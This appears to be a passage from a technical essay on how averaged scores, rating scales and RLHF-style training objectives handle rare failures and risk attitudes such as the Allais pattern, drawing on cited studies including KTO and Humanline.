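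None of this measures how people weight the chances of good and bad text, so researchers who apply these functions to AI systems have had to borrow them. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, explicitly assume that people distort the probabilities of model outputs in the same way as those of money. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, used the values 0.61 and 0.69 for simulated users judging a robot's uncertain movements, and left tests with people to future work. An evaluator should therefore use the functions to check whether plausible weighting could change a ranking, not to calculate a corrected score.

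### A procedure for two score distributions

1. **Set the utilities.** Decide what each quality level is worth to the people the evaluation represents. If the scale's lowest score understates how bad failures are, use the failure rate they would tolerate to set a lower one. This can settle the matter by itself. If a failure is worth −10,000, both the average and the weighted value prefer the steady system.
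2. **Check for dominance.** For each system, find the share of outputs at or above every quality level. If one system is at least as high throughout, and sampling error can't explain this, rank it first and stop.
3. **Calculate the average and the weighted value.** With n scores sorted from best to worst, the k-th score gets a weight of w(k/n) − w((k − 1)/n), and tied scores can go in any order. Try several values of γ between 0.5 and 1, a weighting function that neglects rare events, and disappointment aversion with β up to about 2.
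4. **Repeat the calculation on resampled data.** The weighted value can depend heavily on one or two failures. If 100 outputs from the uneven system include 10 excellent ones and no failures, its weighted value is 83.7. One failure in place of a good answer lowers this to 76.7, and a second lowers it to 73.4, while the average falls only from 82 to 81.2 and 80.4.
5. **Report where the ranking changes.** If every plausible model agrees with the average, the evaluator can say so. Otherwise she should give the tipping point, for example that the uneven system wins unless γ is below about 0.75, and then find out how her own raters choose by giving them the paired test described earlier.

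## Rating single outputs or judging whole systems

A ranking by average score can be wrong even if every rater maximizes expected utility, because the scores may misstate what the outputs are worth. This problem is unrelated to the Allais paradox. An evaluator should check for it first, or she may blame the raters' attitude to risk for a fault in the rating scale.

An average treats every step on the scale as the same difference in value, but raters may not. Suppose scores of 1 to 5 stand for answers worth 0, 50, 70, 85 and 100 to a rater. A system that always scores 3 is worth 70 to her. A system that scores 5 in 60% of cases and 1 in the rest averages 3.4 but is worth only 60. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey of 38 papers that used such scales, often called Likert scales. The researchers treated the steps as equal in 31 of the papers and justified this in only one. A common correction,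 subtracting each rater's mean score and dividing by the spread of her scores, doesn't help here because it shifts and stretches the whole scale but leaves the steps in the same proportion.

### Rounding and forced answers

A five-point scale can reverse a ranking even if the steps are equal. Suppose a rater privately values outputs from 0 to 5 and rounds each value up to a whole number. System X always produces outputs worth 3.0, while half of system Y's outputs are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1. Y gets the higher average score, 3.5 to X's 3, although its outputs are worth only 2.6 on average.

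| | Average worth | Scores after rounding up | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Y | 2.6 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 |

X is better by 0.4 points but scores 0.5 lower, because rounding adds nothing to X's outputs and 0.9 points to each of Y's. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that the order reverses whenever the difference between these two amounts is larger than the better system's true lead. Rounding up adds less than a full point, so it can't overturn a lead of one point or more. Rounding to the nearest whole number can also reverse the order. If X's outputs are all worth 3.4, and half of Y's are worth 2.6 and half 3.6, X scores 3 and Y averages 3.5.

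How much this matters depends on how varied the outputs are. Rounding up adds about half a point on average when a system's outputs are spread widely over the scale, so the errors nearly cancel if both systems are like this. The risk is greatest when one system is very steady, since all its outputs may fall just above or just below a step. The Allais pattern is also most likely to matter when a steady system is compared with an uneven one, so an evaluator could easily mistake one problem for the other.

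Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous scale, but a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, which Zouhar and colleagues gave their translators, may be good enough. Rounding to these steps shifts a score by less than 5 points out of 100, compared with up to 20 on a five-point scale. The translators also preferred the stepped scale, rating it 3.8 out of 5 and the continuous one 3.3. Finer steps would probably add little precision, because two translators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average, and one translator's scores differed by 8 to 14 when they unknowingly scored a translation twice.

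A rater may also think that more than one answer is reasonable. Suppose raters are asked whether a reply is offensive, and 10% say yes, 60% say no, and 30% think it depends on who reads it. If they must all choose yes or no, the share who say yes could be anything from 10% to 40%, depending on how the undecided raters choose. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove that forced answers don't contain enough information to recover what raters thought, unless the instructions cover such cases. When they compared language models as replacements for human raters on a toxicity task, the model that looked best under forced answers was 30% less consistent with people's decisions than the truly best model, which ranked second from last under forced answers. An evaluator can avoid this by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters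 when to use it.

### Combining the scores of different raters

Raters who use the scale differently don't have equal influence on an average. If one rater uses the whole range from 0 to 100 and two others give every output between 70 and 90, the first can change the average more than either of the others.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rater with the wide range | 50 | 70 |
| Each of the two others | 86 | 80 |
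| Average | 74 | 76.7 |
| Average after stretching each rater's range to 0–100 | 70 | 56.7 |

Y wins on the raw scores although two of the three raters prefer X. Stretching the narrow ranges makes X the winner. This corrects the scores if the two raters stayed between 70 and 90 just to be polite, but it exaggerates their opinions if they thought all the outputs were fairly good.

According to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, Boutilier proved that such averages are meaningful if the raters' preferences satisfy continuity and if all raters agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give them the same two scores. In translation, an evaluator can come close to meeting the second condition by showing every rater a correct reference translation and a terrible translation. This doesn't work for stories or conversation, because people disagree about what the best output would be.

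Shared endpoints solve only part of the problem. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) points out that the worst outcome in a set need not have the same value for every person. A wrong drug dose might be the worst output for both a nurse and a student, but it could be disastrous for the nurse's patient and only lose the student a mark. Scoring it 0 for both hides that difference and gives each person's whole range the same weight, much as an election gives each voter one vote. That may well be fair, but the evaluator should know that she has made this choice.

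Harshness is easier to deal with. A rater who takes 10 points off everything lowers every system equally, provided that she scores each system equally often. If the harsh raters happen to score more of one system's outputs, a statistical model can correct for it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe one from a tradition called Rasch measurement. In terms of quality, it sets

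log(P(score k)/P(score k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τₖ,

where θ is the quality of the output, δ the difficulty of the question, α the harshness of the rater, and τₖ the height of the step from k − 1 to k. If one rater is a unit harsher than another, her odds of giving a 4 rather than a 3 are about 2.7 times lower. The model estimates the steps from the data, so it doesn't need to assume that they are equal.

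The formula can also reveal that a scale doesn't work. Sachdeva and Boudol used a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness, mostly on five-point questions. The human ratings fitted the model better after several questions, including those about violence and genocide, were reduced to two possible answers. When nine language models rated comments on the original scale, they agreed closely about violence, yet their steps were out of order. So close agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that a scale works. But the formula allows raters to differ only in harshness, not in how widely they spread their scores, so it wouldn't settle the example with the wide and narrow ranges. Also, θ measures how readily people give an output high scores, which need not be proportional to how much they value it.

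Some evaluators take a majority vote on each output instead of averaging. If only one of three raters calls a reply offensive, they count it as acceptable. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish disagreement caused by error, which evaluators should remove, from disagreement that reflects people's different experiences, which they should keep. A majority vote removes both kinds, which helps if the third rater misread the reply but leaves out a serious failure if a third of users would be offended. A failure rate based on majority votes can therefore be much too low, and it is better to report how many raters objected to each output.

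### How evaluators ask now

In practice, evaluators mix several ways of asking. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long generated texts. They found these formats, and some papers used more than one:

| Format | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Yes or no, or another two-way choice | 26% |
| Comparing two outputs | 22% |
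| Likert scale | 22% |
| Numeric scale | 21% |
| Sorting into categories | 13% |
| Ranking | 3% |

Raters don't judge a whole system in any of these formats. The evaluations are also small. Among the papers that gave numbers, the median was three raters and 170 outputs, and none of the researchers had calculated in advance how many outputs they needed. If a system fails 1% of the time, a sample of 170 outputs has an 18% chance of containing no failures.

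Language models are increasingly replacing human raters. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found that language models judged outputs in 46% of 2025 papers on text generation, while people did so in 43%. Only 16% of that year's papers reported checking a model's judgments against people's. Even a model that reproduced human scores perfectly would not help with the Allais pattern, because averaging its scores would produce the same ranking as averaging the human scores.

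Two large evaluations show how much human work the common formats require. At WMT25, the 2025 round of an annual machine translation competition, 36 teams took part. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that the budget was too small for people to evaluate every system. For each pair of languages, people typically evaluated 18 systems by marking errors and scoring each translation, and an automatic metric ranked the rest. In *HEART* (2026), a test of emotional support, 16 language models and several people continued 300 conversations. Fifteen annotators judged each pair of replies on a five-point preference scale, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, which come from chess and give each competitor one number based on wins and losses. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) also ranks models by people's preferences, and uses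 a language model only to analyse the conversations afterwards.

The ranking of systems can depend on the rating format. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* describes a method that yields two scores from the same annotations, one based on overall ratings and the other on a weighted count of errors. The two scores ranked translation systems inconsistently. An error count has no upper limit, so a translation with 40 serious mistakes can count as far worse than one with ten. On a scale that stops at 0, both might get 0.

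The number of outputs a rater sees at once also matters. When the translators in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment saw one translation at a time, the human translator came fifth of ten with an average of 75.5. When they saw three at a time, the human came third with 81.3, ahead of two machine systems that had scored slightly higher before. Showing three at once also gave the closest agreement between raters and cut the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds. The drawback is that a score then depends partly on the other translations on the screen. A translation scored very slightly lower when shown with a much better one, so the evaluator should shuffle which systems appear together.

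### Asking about the systems themselves

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed a different approach, which they call system-level probabilistic assessment. Raters read several outputs from each system and then judge the systems. It works as follows:

1. Recruit people who represent the intended users. Draw a few prompts for each rater from the prompts that users are likely to send, and show her one output from each system for every prompt.
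2. Ask her how likely it is, as a percentage, that X is the better writer of the two.
3. As an optional check, also ask for the chance that Y is better than X. The two answers should add up to about 100%. Exclude anyone whose answers add up to more than 110%.
4. Average the answers and test whether the result differs from 50%.

The rater decides how to weigh a system's good outputs against its bad ones, and the method doesn't require her to satisfy the independence axiom. It does assume that she can state her confidence without systematic error.

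The method avoids the problem of raters with different scales, since a 70% chance means the same thing whoever states it. But it measures confidence, which isn't the same as strength of preference. Suppose 60 raters think there is a 55% chance that X is better, and another 40 put it at 10%. The average is 37%, so Y wins, although most raters lean towards X. The 40 may be more confident because they noticed something important, or because they are confident people. They may also think Y is only slightly better. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the method doesn't measure how large a preference is, so a firm can't tell from a high percentage whether switching systems is worth the expense.

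The wording of the question also matters. A reader may think an uneven novelist is the better writer and still prefer a steady one for a weekly column. If the evaluator wants to know which system people would choose, she should ask which one they would rather use, and for how many requests.

### The story experiment

In 2022, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the method on stories by a human and by four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest). The researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the answers of 90. Each person read five stories from each of the five sources, all on the same five prompts, without knowing which source was human.

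The researchers decided in advance what the right answers were. Each model should beat the next smaller one, because larger models were known to write better. The human should beat ada. The human and davinci should tie, because a 2021 study had found that people couldn't tell davinci's text from human text.

The raters gave a percentage for each of the five comparisons and scored one story by each writer on a scale of 1 to 5. The last column of the table is the first writer's average score minus the second's.

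| Comparison | Expected | Chance that the first is better | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada and human | human better | 42.0% (10% level) | −0.822 (1% level) |
| babbage and ada | babbage better | 68.8% (1% level) | 0.644 (1% level) |
| curie and babbage | curie better | 63.0% (1% level) | 0.322 (not significant) |
| davinci and curie | davinci better | 57.5% (1% level) | 0.244 (not significant) |
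| human and davinci | equal | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.389 (10% level) |

The brackets give the level at which each result was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky count all five results as expected for the system-level question and two of the five for the averaged scores.

The comparison was uneven because the percentages drew on five stories by each writer and the scores on only one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that this is fair because each method produced the same number of answers per rater. But quality varies from story to story, and someone who has read five has much better evidence about the writer. If each rater had scored all five stories, the noise from this variation would have been about 2.2 times smaller, since it falls with the square root of the number of stories. The average scores also put the four models in the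 expected order, but the results weren't statistically significant in two cases, and more scores might have made them so.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reject this explanation because they calculate that all their tests had a statistical power of almost 1. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size, and they used the differences they had observed. The calculation can't be right for the two results that missed significance. If the true difference were exactly as large as the non-significant one observed, the same experiment would miss it about half the time or more.

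The human writer is a weak standard for judging the averaged scores. People who can't tell two writers apart don't necessarily like them equally, and the experiment used a later version of davinci than the 2021 study could have tested. The researchers also cut the human stories so that none was longer than the longest machine story on the same prompt, which may have removed some endings. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think the human's lower average score than davinci's was probably a mistake, but readers may have preferred davinci's complete stories to shortened human ones. The 54.4% counts as a success only because it wasn't significantly different from 50%, and failing to find a difference is poor evidence that there is none.

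When judging whole systems, raters put the chance that the human was better than ada at only 58%, compared with 69% for babbage over ada. This result was significant only at the 10% level. It is surprising because, if the human writes about as well as davinci, the gap between the human and ada should be the widest. Perhaps raters disagreed more about the human stories than the machine ones, but we can't tell from the averages.

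The experiment also doesn't test independence. If a larger model dominates a smaller one, people with Allais preferences should choose it, and averaged scores should rank it first too. If the scores don't, the cause must be something other than a violation of independence, such as noise or the rating scale. To test independence, an evaluator would have to ask about the same two systems again after mixing each with a third, as in the paired test for raters. No later experiment appears to have done this with system-level percentages, or to have repeated the story experiment with equal numbers of stories.

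### How many outputs a rater needs to see

In a second experiment, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky varied how many images raters saw before judging. They used two forms of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. One received the prompt as written, and the other received the same words in random order, so that "ball on a chair" might become "chair on a ball". Each rater compared the two forms four times, after seeing one, two, four and eight images from each. The researchers renamed both forms each time, so raters thought they were judging eight different generators.

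Raters preferred the unscrambled form at every sample size. They were surprisingly confident after a single image. From two images on, they became more certain as they saw more, but going from four to eight made less difference than going from two to four. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore recommend at least four examples. Percentages from experiments with different numbers of examples aren't comparable, because 60% after two images might have become 75% after eight.

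Only 29 of the 60 raters remained after the researchers excluded those who broke the instructions or whose two percentages added to more than 110%. The remaining raters gave more decisive answers. But if an evaluation is meant to represent ordinary users, dropping everyone who struggles with percentages could distort it. The 110% limit is also one-sided, because it excludes someone who answers 70% and 50% but keeps someone who answers 40% and 20%.

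Four or five examples can be enough to notice that one system's typical output is better, but if that system fails 1% of the time, only about 5% of raters who read five outputs will see a failure. If those raters lower their answer from 60% to 10%, the average falls only to about 57.5%, and the system that fails still wins. Translators needed 54 seconds per passage to mark errors and give a score. At that rate, a rater would need four and a half hours per system to read the roughly 300 outputs that make seeing a failure very likely.

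An evaluator can avoid this problem by measuring the failure rate separately and showing it to raters. For a 1% failure rate, she could show a summary of 100 outputs with exactly one failure, or state the rate in words. Every rater then judges the same lottery and knows about the failures without having to see one by chance.

### What each method can and can't detect

The hospital example shows how the alternatives differ before and after failures replace the 89% of good answers that both systems share. Failed, good and excellent answers are again worth 0, 80 and 100. Each cell lists the steady system first.

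| Measure | Shared 89% good | Shared 89% failed |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80 and 81.2 | 8.8 and 10 |
| Failure rate | 0% and 1% | 89% and 90% |
| Win rate, with ties as half a win | 45.5% and 54.5% | about 50% each |
| Score that 95% of outputs reach | 80 and 80 | 0 and 0 |
| Average of the worst 5% of outputs | 80 and 64 | 0 and 0 |

A hospital with Allais preferences wants the steady system in the first case and the uneven one in the second. None of these measures gives that answer alone, but the overall average and the average of the worst 5% can give it together. If the hospital puts 90% of the weight on the first and 10% on the second, the steady system scores 80 and the uneven one 79.5. In the second case, after the failures, they score 7.9 and 9.0, so the uneven system scores higher. The preference switches in this way for any weight on the worst outputs above about 7%. This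 is a simple case of rank-dependent utility, in which the worst outputs get extra weight, and it is much easier to explain to a hospital manager than a weighting curve.

Publishing the average and the failure rate side by side leaves the trade-off to whoever uses the results, which seems right when different buyers face different risks. A buyer who subtracts a fixed number of points for each percentage point of failures is still maximizing expected utility, because she is in effect giving failures a lower score. A buyer who cares more about going from 1% to zero than from 90% to 89% is not maximizing expected utility, but she can still act on that preference if she has both numbers. Measuring the failure rate precisely takes many outputs. If an evaluator finds no failures in 300 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To distinguish a rate of 1% from 2% with the usual 80% chance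 of detecting the difference, she needs about 2,300 outputs per system. However, raters only have to say whether each output failed, which is much quicker than scoring it.

A single cut-off in the distribution, such as the score that 95% of outputs reach, doesn't require equal steps on the scale, because each rater's scores only have to put the outputs in the right order. In the hospital example, the 95% cut-off misses the failures because they make up less than 5% of outputs. The average of the worst 5% includes them, but it needs a scale that is accurate at the bottom, where many scales have a floor. It also uses only one output in 20, so 170 outputs would leave eight or nine to average.

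Win rates are attractive mainly because they need no rating scale, but they discard how strongly each person prefers the winner. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the preferences are worth 1 and 10 points, the second option is better by 2.3 points on average. With a standard formula for random error in people's choices, the first option still wins 51% of comparisons. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of systems. Comparing every pair of 18 translation systems takes 153 comparisons per passage, while rating them takes 18 scores. Zouhar and colleagues note that evaluators who compare only some of the pairs need a statistical model to correct for some systems facing stronger opponents, which makes the final ranking harder to interpret than a simple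 average.

Win rates may not even produce a ranking. Suppose three systems answer the same three prompts with these scores:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| B | 70 | 90 | 50 |
| C | 90 | 50 | 70 |

B beats A on two prompts out of three, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. An Elo rating would make all three equal and hide this cycle. Judgements of whole systems can also form a cycle. If one rater is certain that the order from best to worst is A, B, C, another that it is B, C, A, and a third that it is C, A, B, their average probability is 67% that A is better than B, 67% that B is better than C, and 67% that C is better than A. Average scores can't form a cycle, because numbers always have a consistent order.

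| Method | What the evaluator assumes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average with a separate failure rate | Equal steps between acceptable outputs, and comparable raters | Needs thousands of outputs to compare rare failures |
| Win rate | Every win matters equally | Ignores how bad the losing output was |
| Score that 95% of outputs reach | Scores put outputs in the right order | Misses any failure rarer than 5% |
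| Average of the worst 5% | An accurate scale for bad outputs | Uses few of the outputs, so it is noisy |
| System-level judgement | Raters can picture the system from what they see and state their confidence accurately | Slow to collect, and doesn't measure how much better a system is |

For most evaluations, the average with a separate failure rate is probably the best place to start, because the evaluator can calculate the average of the worst outputs from the same scores. If the same system does best on all three measures, system-level judgements are unlikely to be worth the extra reading. If not, she can describe both systems, including their measured failure rates, to the people who will use them and ask which one they would rather have.

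## Training a model on averaged scores

An evaluator can report both an average score and a failure rate and let each buyer weigh them. A training algorithm usually needs a single number to increase, and developers commonly use expected reward, which has the same form as an averaged score. The assumption behind the average then affects the model's behavior as well as its ranking.

### From human choices to an expected reward

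The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, describe the standard version, which starts from a model that can already follow instructions:

1. People see two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each output a number r that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, output A beats output B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).
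3. The developers adjust the language model to raise the average reward of its outputs, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

In symbols, the third step maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where x is a prompt, y is an output, π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one distribution is from another, and β sets the size of the penalty.

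People in this procedure judge finished outputs rather than whole systems, and the formula weights each output's reward by its probability. Suppose training could only lead to the hospital's steady system or its uneven one, with rewards of 0, 80 and 100 for failed, good and excellent answers. If the penalty is the same for both systems, training will produce the uneven one even if the hospital wants the steady one, because the uneven system's average reward is higher, at 81.2.

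The expected reward is also a sum over prompts, so the best way to answer one prompt doesn't depend on how well the model answers the others, unless the model's limited capacity links them. Someone with Allais preferences may want it to depend on that. She might accept a risky answer to one prompt if the model often fails on others anyway, but refuse it if that answer would create the only chance of failure.

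The second step can misrepresent how bad failures are. Suppose people choose a good answer over a clumsy one 95% of the time and over a dangerous one 99% of the time. The formula puts the clumsy answer 2.9 points below the good one and the dangerous answer 4.6 points below it. The dangerous answer looks only 1.6 times as bad as the clumsy one, although it might do thousands of times as much harm. The reward reflects how consistently people choose, so it need not be a linear function of utility.

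### What is linear and what is not

The expected reward is linear in the model's output distribution, but the penalty is not. Suppose the starting model gives two equally rewarded answers, A and B, half the time each. A model that always gives A has a penalty of 0.69β, as does one that always gives B. Mixing those two models equally recreates the starting model, which has no penalty. The mixture therefore scores higher than either model alone, whereas independence requires a mixture of two equally good lotteries to be exactly as good as each.

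This departure from independence depends on how likely the starting model was to give each answer, which users have no reason to care about, so it doesn't represent anyone's attitude to risk. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls the whole objective a "regularised expected-utility problem" and treats the penalty as a cost of adjustment.

The solution to this problem has a simple form. Training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model is the uneven system, the rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1, and β is 0.5:

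| | Failed | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Trained model | 0.2% | 85.5% | 14.3% |

The trained model fails less often and gives more excellent answers, so it dominates the starting model. Gans proves that this always happens when the reward equals the true quality of the output. Rank-dependent utility and expected utility both rank a dominant option higher, so a rater with Allais preferences should also prefer the trained model. Her preferences conflict with the objective only when there is a trade-off, for example when one of two training runs produces more excellent answers but also more failures. If the reward partly reflects something irrelevant, such as a confident tone, the guarantee no longer holds and training can lower quality.

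Some training methods are nonlinear in a different way. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) studies tasks in which every answer is either right or wrong. It shows that several popular algorithms maximize the average, across questions, of some increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. For the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, the function is the probability itself. Training only on the model's correct answers comes close to using the logarithm of the probability. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that rescales rewards within each group of answers, comes close to using the arcsine of its square root.

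Ranking models by the average logarithm of their accuracy can violate independence. Suppose model A answers each of two questions correctly 50% of the time, while model B answers one correctly 90% of the time and the other 15% of the time. B has the higher average accuracy, 52.5%, but A has the higher average logarithm, −0.69 against −1.00. If a perfect system handles 90% of the requests in both cases, A's setup is right 95% of the time on both questions, and B's is right 99% of the time on one and 91.5% on the other. The order then reverses, with B's average logarithm slightly higher, at −0.049 against −0.051.

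Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain probability. If the model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly, the choice of function doesn't change the best possible result. So an algorithm can violate the independence axiom without bringing training any closer to what raters want.

### KTO and the value of gains and losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues based a training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), on prospect theory's value function for gains and losses. They left out the theory's probability weighting function because people do not see a language model's full probability distribution. That reason applies to a rater who judges a single output, but not to a buyer who has read a system's failure rate.

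KTO needs only a label for each output, desirable or undesirable. It takes the logarithm of how much more likely the output has become since training began, and compares this with a reference point based on how far the whole model has moved. An S-shaped curve turns the difference into a value. The curve is flat at both ends, so examples that are very easy or very hard for the model have little effect. This can help when an example is hard because somebody labelled it wrongly.

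With models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, a common method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. When the researchers replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line, the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 6.1%.

But these results are weak evidence of how people value text. The "gains" in KTO are changes in the log probability of an output, which users never see. KTO also generally worked best when the desirable examples had between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones, whereas human loss aversion gives losses more weight than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that benchmarks reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones, and that preventing toxic text may need the opposite balance. They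 also write that the value function for text is almost certainly different from the one for money.

Even an accurate value function with a fixed reference point can't explain the Allais choices without probability weighting. KTO's reference point does move, but it changes with the model during training, not with what a user has come to expect.

### Humanline and the weighting of probabilities

*Humanline* adds the part that KTO left out. Liu and colleagues wanted to explain why online training usually produces better models than offline training. In online training, the model keeps generating new outputs, which a person or program judges. Offline training uses a fixed collection of outputs, often from other models, so it is faster and cheaper.

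They first claim that training should maximize the value of outputs weighted by how likely people *perceive* them to be. They prove that a set of training examples gives a good estimate of this value if its distribution is close enough to the perceived one. Perceived probabilities are a distorted version of the current model's probabilities, so fresh outputs from that model should usually match them more closely than old outputs from another model. Selecting examples that match the perceived distribution would be better still, and these examples could come from anywhere.

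To do this, Liu and colleagues adapt a standard technique called rejection sampling. For each token (a word or part of a word), they divide its probability under the current model by its probability under a reference model, then divide that ratio by the largest ratio possible. Ordinary rejection sampling keeps the token with a probability equal to the resulting fraction. Humanline sampling first raises the fraction to the power γ, the constant in Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function. If γ is 0.61, a token whose ratio is a quarter of the maximum has a 43% chance of being kept, compared with 25% under ordinary rejection sampling.

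The main experiments use a simpler procedure with two parts:

- **Clipping:** the ratio for each token can't go below 0.22 or above 4.48.
- **Syncing:** every so many steps, the reference model is replaced by the previous version of the model in training.

Liu and colleagues prove that GRPO's form of clipping is a special case of a more general version of their sampling rule. They conclude that GRPO already accounts for human perception to some extent.

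For the first test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of its answers that beat those of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, after a correction for length.

| Method | Offline | Offline with humanline changes | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 |

Online training was 1.3 to 1.6 times better than offline training, and the humanline changes closed the gap. With GRPO, the humanline version took less than a sixth as long as online training. In the second test, a smaller model learned to solve mathematics problems. With the humanline changes, it reached about 59% accuracy, the same as with ordinary online training, while generating new answers only once every 64 steps.

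The changes don't match the results of online training with every dataset. When the researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model on outputs from one source, humanline DPO scored 56.3%, compared with 66.5% for online training. With outputs from another source, it scored 67.5%.

### Does better training confirm the psychology?

These results are useful for engineering, but they don't show that people weight the probabilities of text the way they weight the probabilities of money, because no human raters took part in the tests. A reward model labelled the instruction data, another language model judged the results, and the mathematics problems had correct answers.

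Most of the improvement also came from syncing rather than from clipping, the part of the method that stands for probability weighting. Without syncing, the model did about as badly as after ordinary offline training, though clipping was still needed to close the rest of the gap. Liu and colleagues justify syncing by saying that the standard for judging a model changes as the model improves, and this reason concerns the reference point rather than the weighting of probabilities.

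Even the clipping is only loosely connected to anyone's perception. The proof derives it from the sampling rule by making a random threshold less and less variable until it becomes a constant. As the variability shrinks, the number representing a person's probability weighting grows to infinity, so it no longer describes anyone. The researchers chose the clipping limits of 0.22 and 4.48 because they worked best in training.

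An earlier step in the proof removes the feature of probability weighting that matters most for ranking systems, the extra weight on the worst outputs. The proof assumes that hardly any outputs are more extreme than the one being weighted, so an output with probability p gets a weight of about p^γ. This is reasonable for the very best and worst outputs. But when there are 100 equally likely outputs, applying it to all of them gives them equal weights, so the worst outputs lose the extra weight that put the steady system first in the hospital example.

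Liu and colleagues give reasons for their assumption: measuring the probabilities that people perceive across a huge number of possible texts is intractable, the formula for money is well established, and researchers have found support for prospect theory in other settings. Their main aim was to improve training. They list the assumption as a limitation and call for new theories of how people perceive the probabilities of model outputs.

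To test this directly, researchers could measure how a group of people weight stated chances of good and bad answers, train one model with those weights and others with different weights, and then ask the same people which model they would rather use. If people did not prefer the model trained with their own weights, the benefits of humanline training would need another explanation, such as more stable learning.

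### What raters believe about the model

A rater may also judge an output by what she thinks the model will do next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a car that never makes mistakes. If a rater assumes the car never makes mistakes and rewards the short road, training may produce a car that tries to take it and drives off the cliff.

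To test whether beliefs matter, the researchers showed one group of people a video of a car driving well, a second group a video of a car drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. After excluding people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers had 46 people in each.

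People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving did. The difference was statistically significant but small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary ratings is less certain.

A simulation shows how raters' wrong beliefs can affect the trained model. An agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff, and simulated raters judged its routes according to how often they thought it moved at random. The table gives the average return after training, where higher is better.

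| | Agent never moves at random | Agent moves at random half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Raters assume no random moves | 7.9 | −8.5 |
| Raters assume random moves half the time | 3.5 | −7.4 |

Correct beliefs gave the better result in both columns, but this wasn't true at every setting. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, raters who assumed it never moved at random produced the best agent.

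This problem comes from raters' wrong beliefs rather than Allais preferences, so the remedy is better information. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the current model's behaviour. They warn that hiding its failures would manipulate the raters. Developers should also tell raters how often any failures too rare to appear in the sample occur.

### Letting users choose among several outputs

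Developers can leave some of the decision until after training by letting a separate program or the user choose from several outputs. Gans argues that this is better when users want different things, because training hard for one objective makes the model less likely to produce answers that suit another. However, each request then takes more computing time.

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, analyse the case in which a user sees k outputs and picks her favourite. They measure a model by the chance that a random user prefers at least one of these outputs to a single output from any rival. The best achievable guarantee is k/(k + 1), or 75% with three outputs. Reaching it requires varied outputs, and RLHF tends not to preserve that variety. If 60% of users like one answer and 40% like another, training may converge on the first, and showing three copies of it helps the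 other 40% no more than showing one.

Their theory is about disagreement between users, but choosing among outputs can also help with the hospital's problem. Suppose the uneven system gives three independent answers and a doctor picks the best. The chance that all three fail is one in a million, and the chance of at least one excellent answer is 27%. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, the best of the three answers is worth 86 to the hospital, while the steady system is still worth 80. The uneven system now ranks first both by average score and by the hospital's preferences. This works only if the doctor can recognize a failed answer and the three answers don't share a mistake.

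### Training against rare failures

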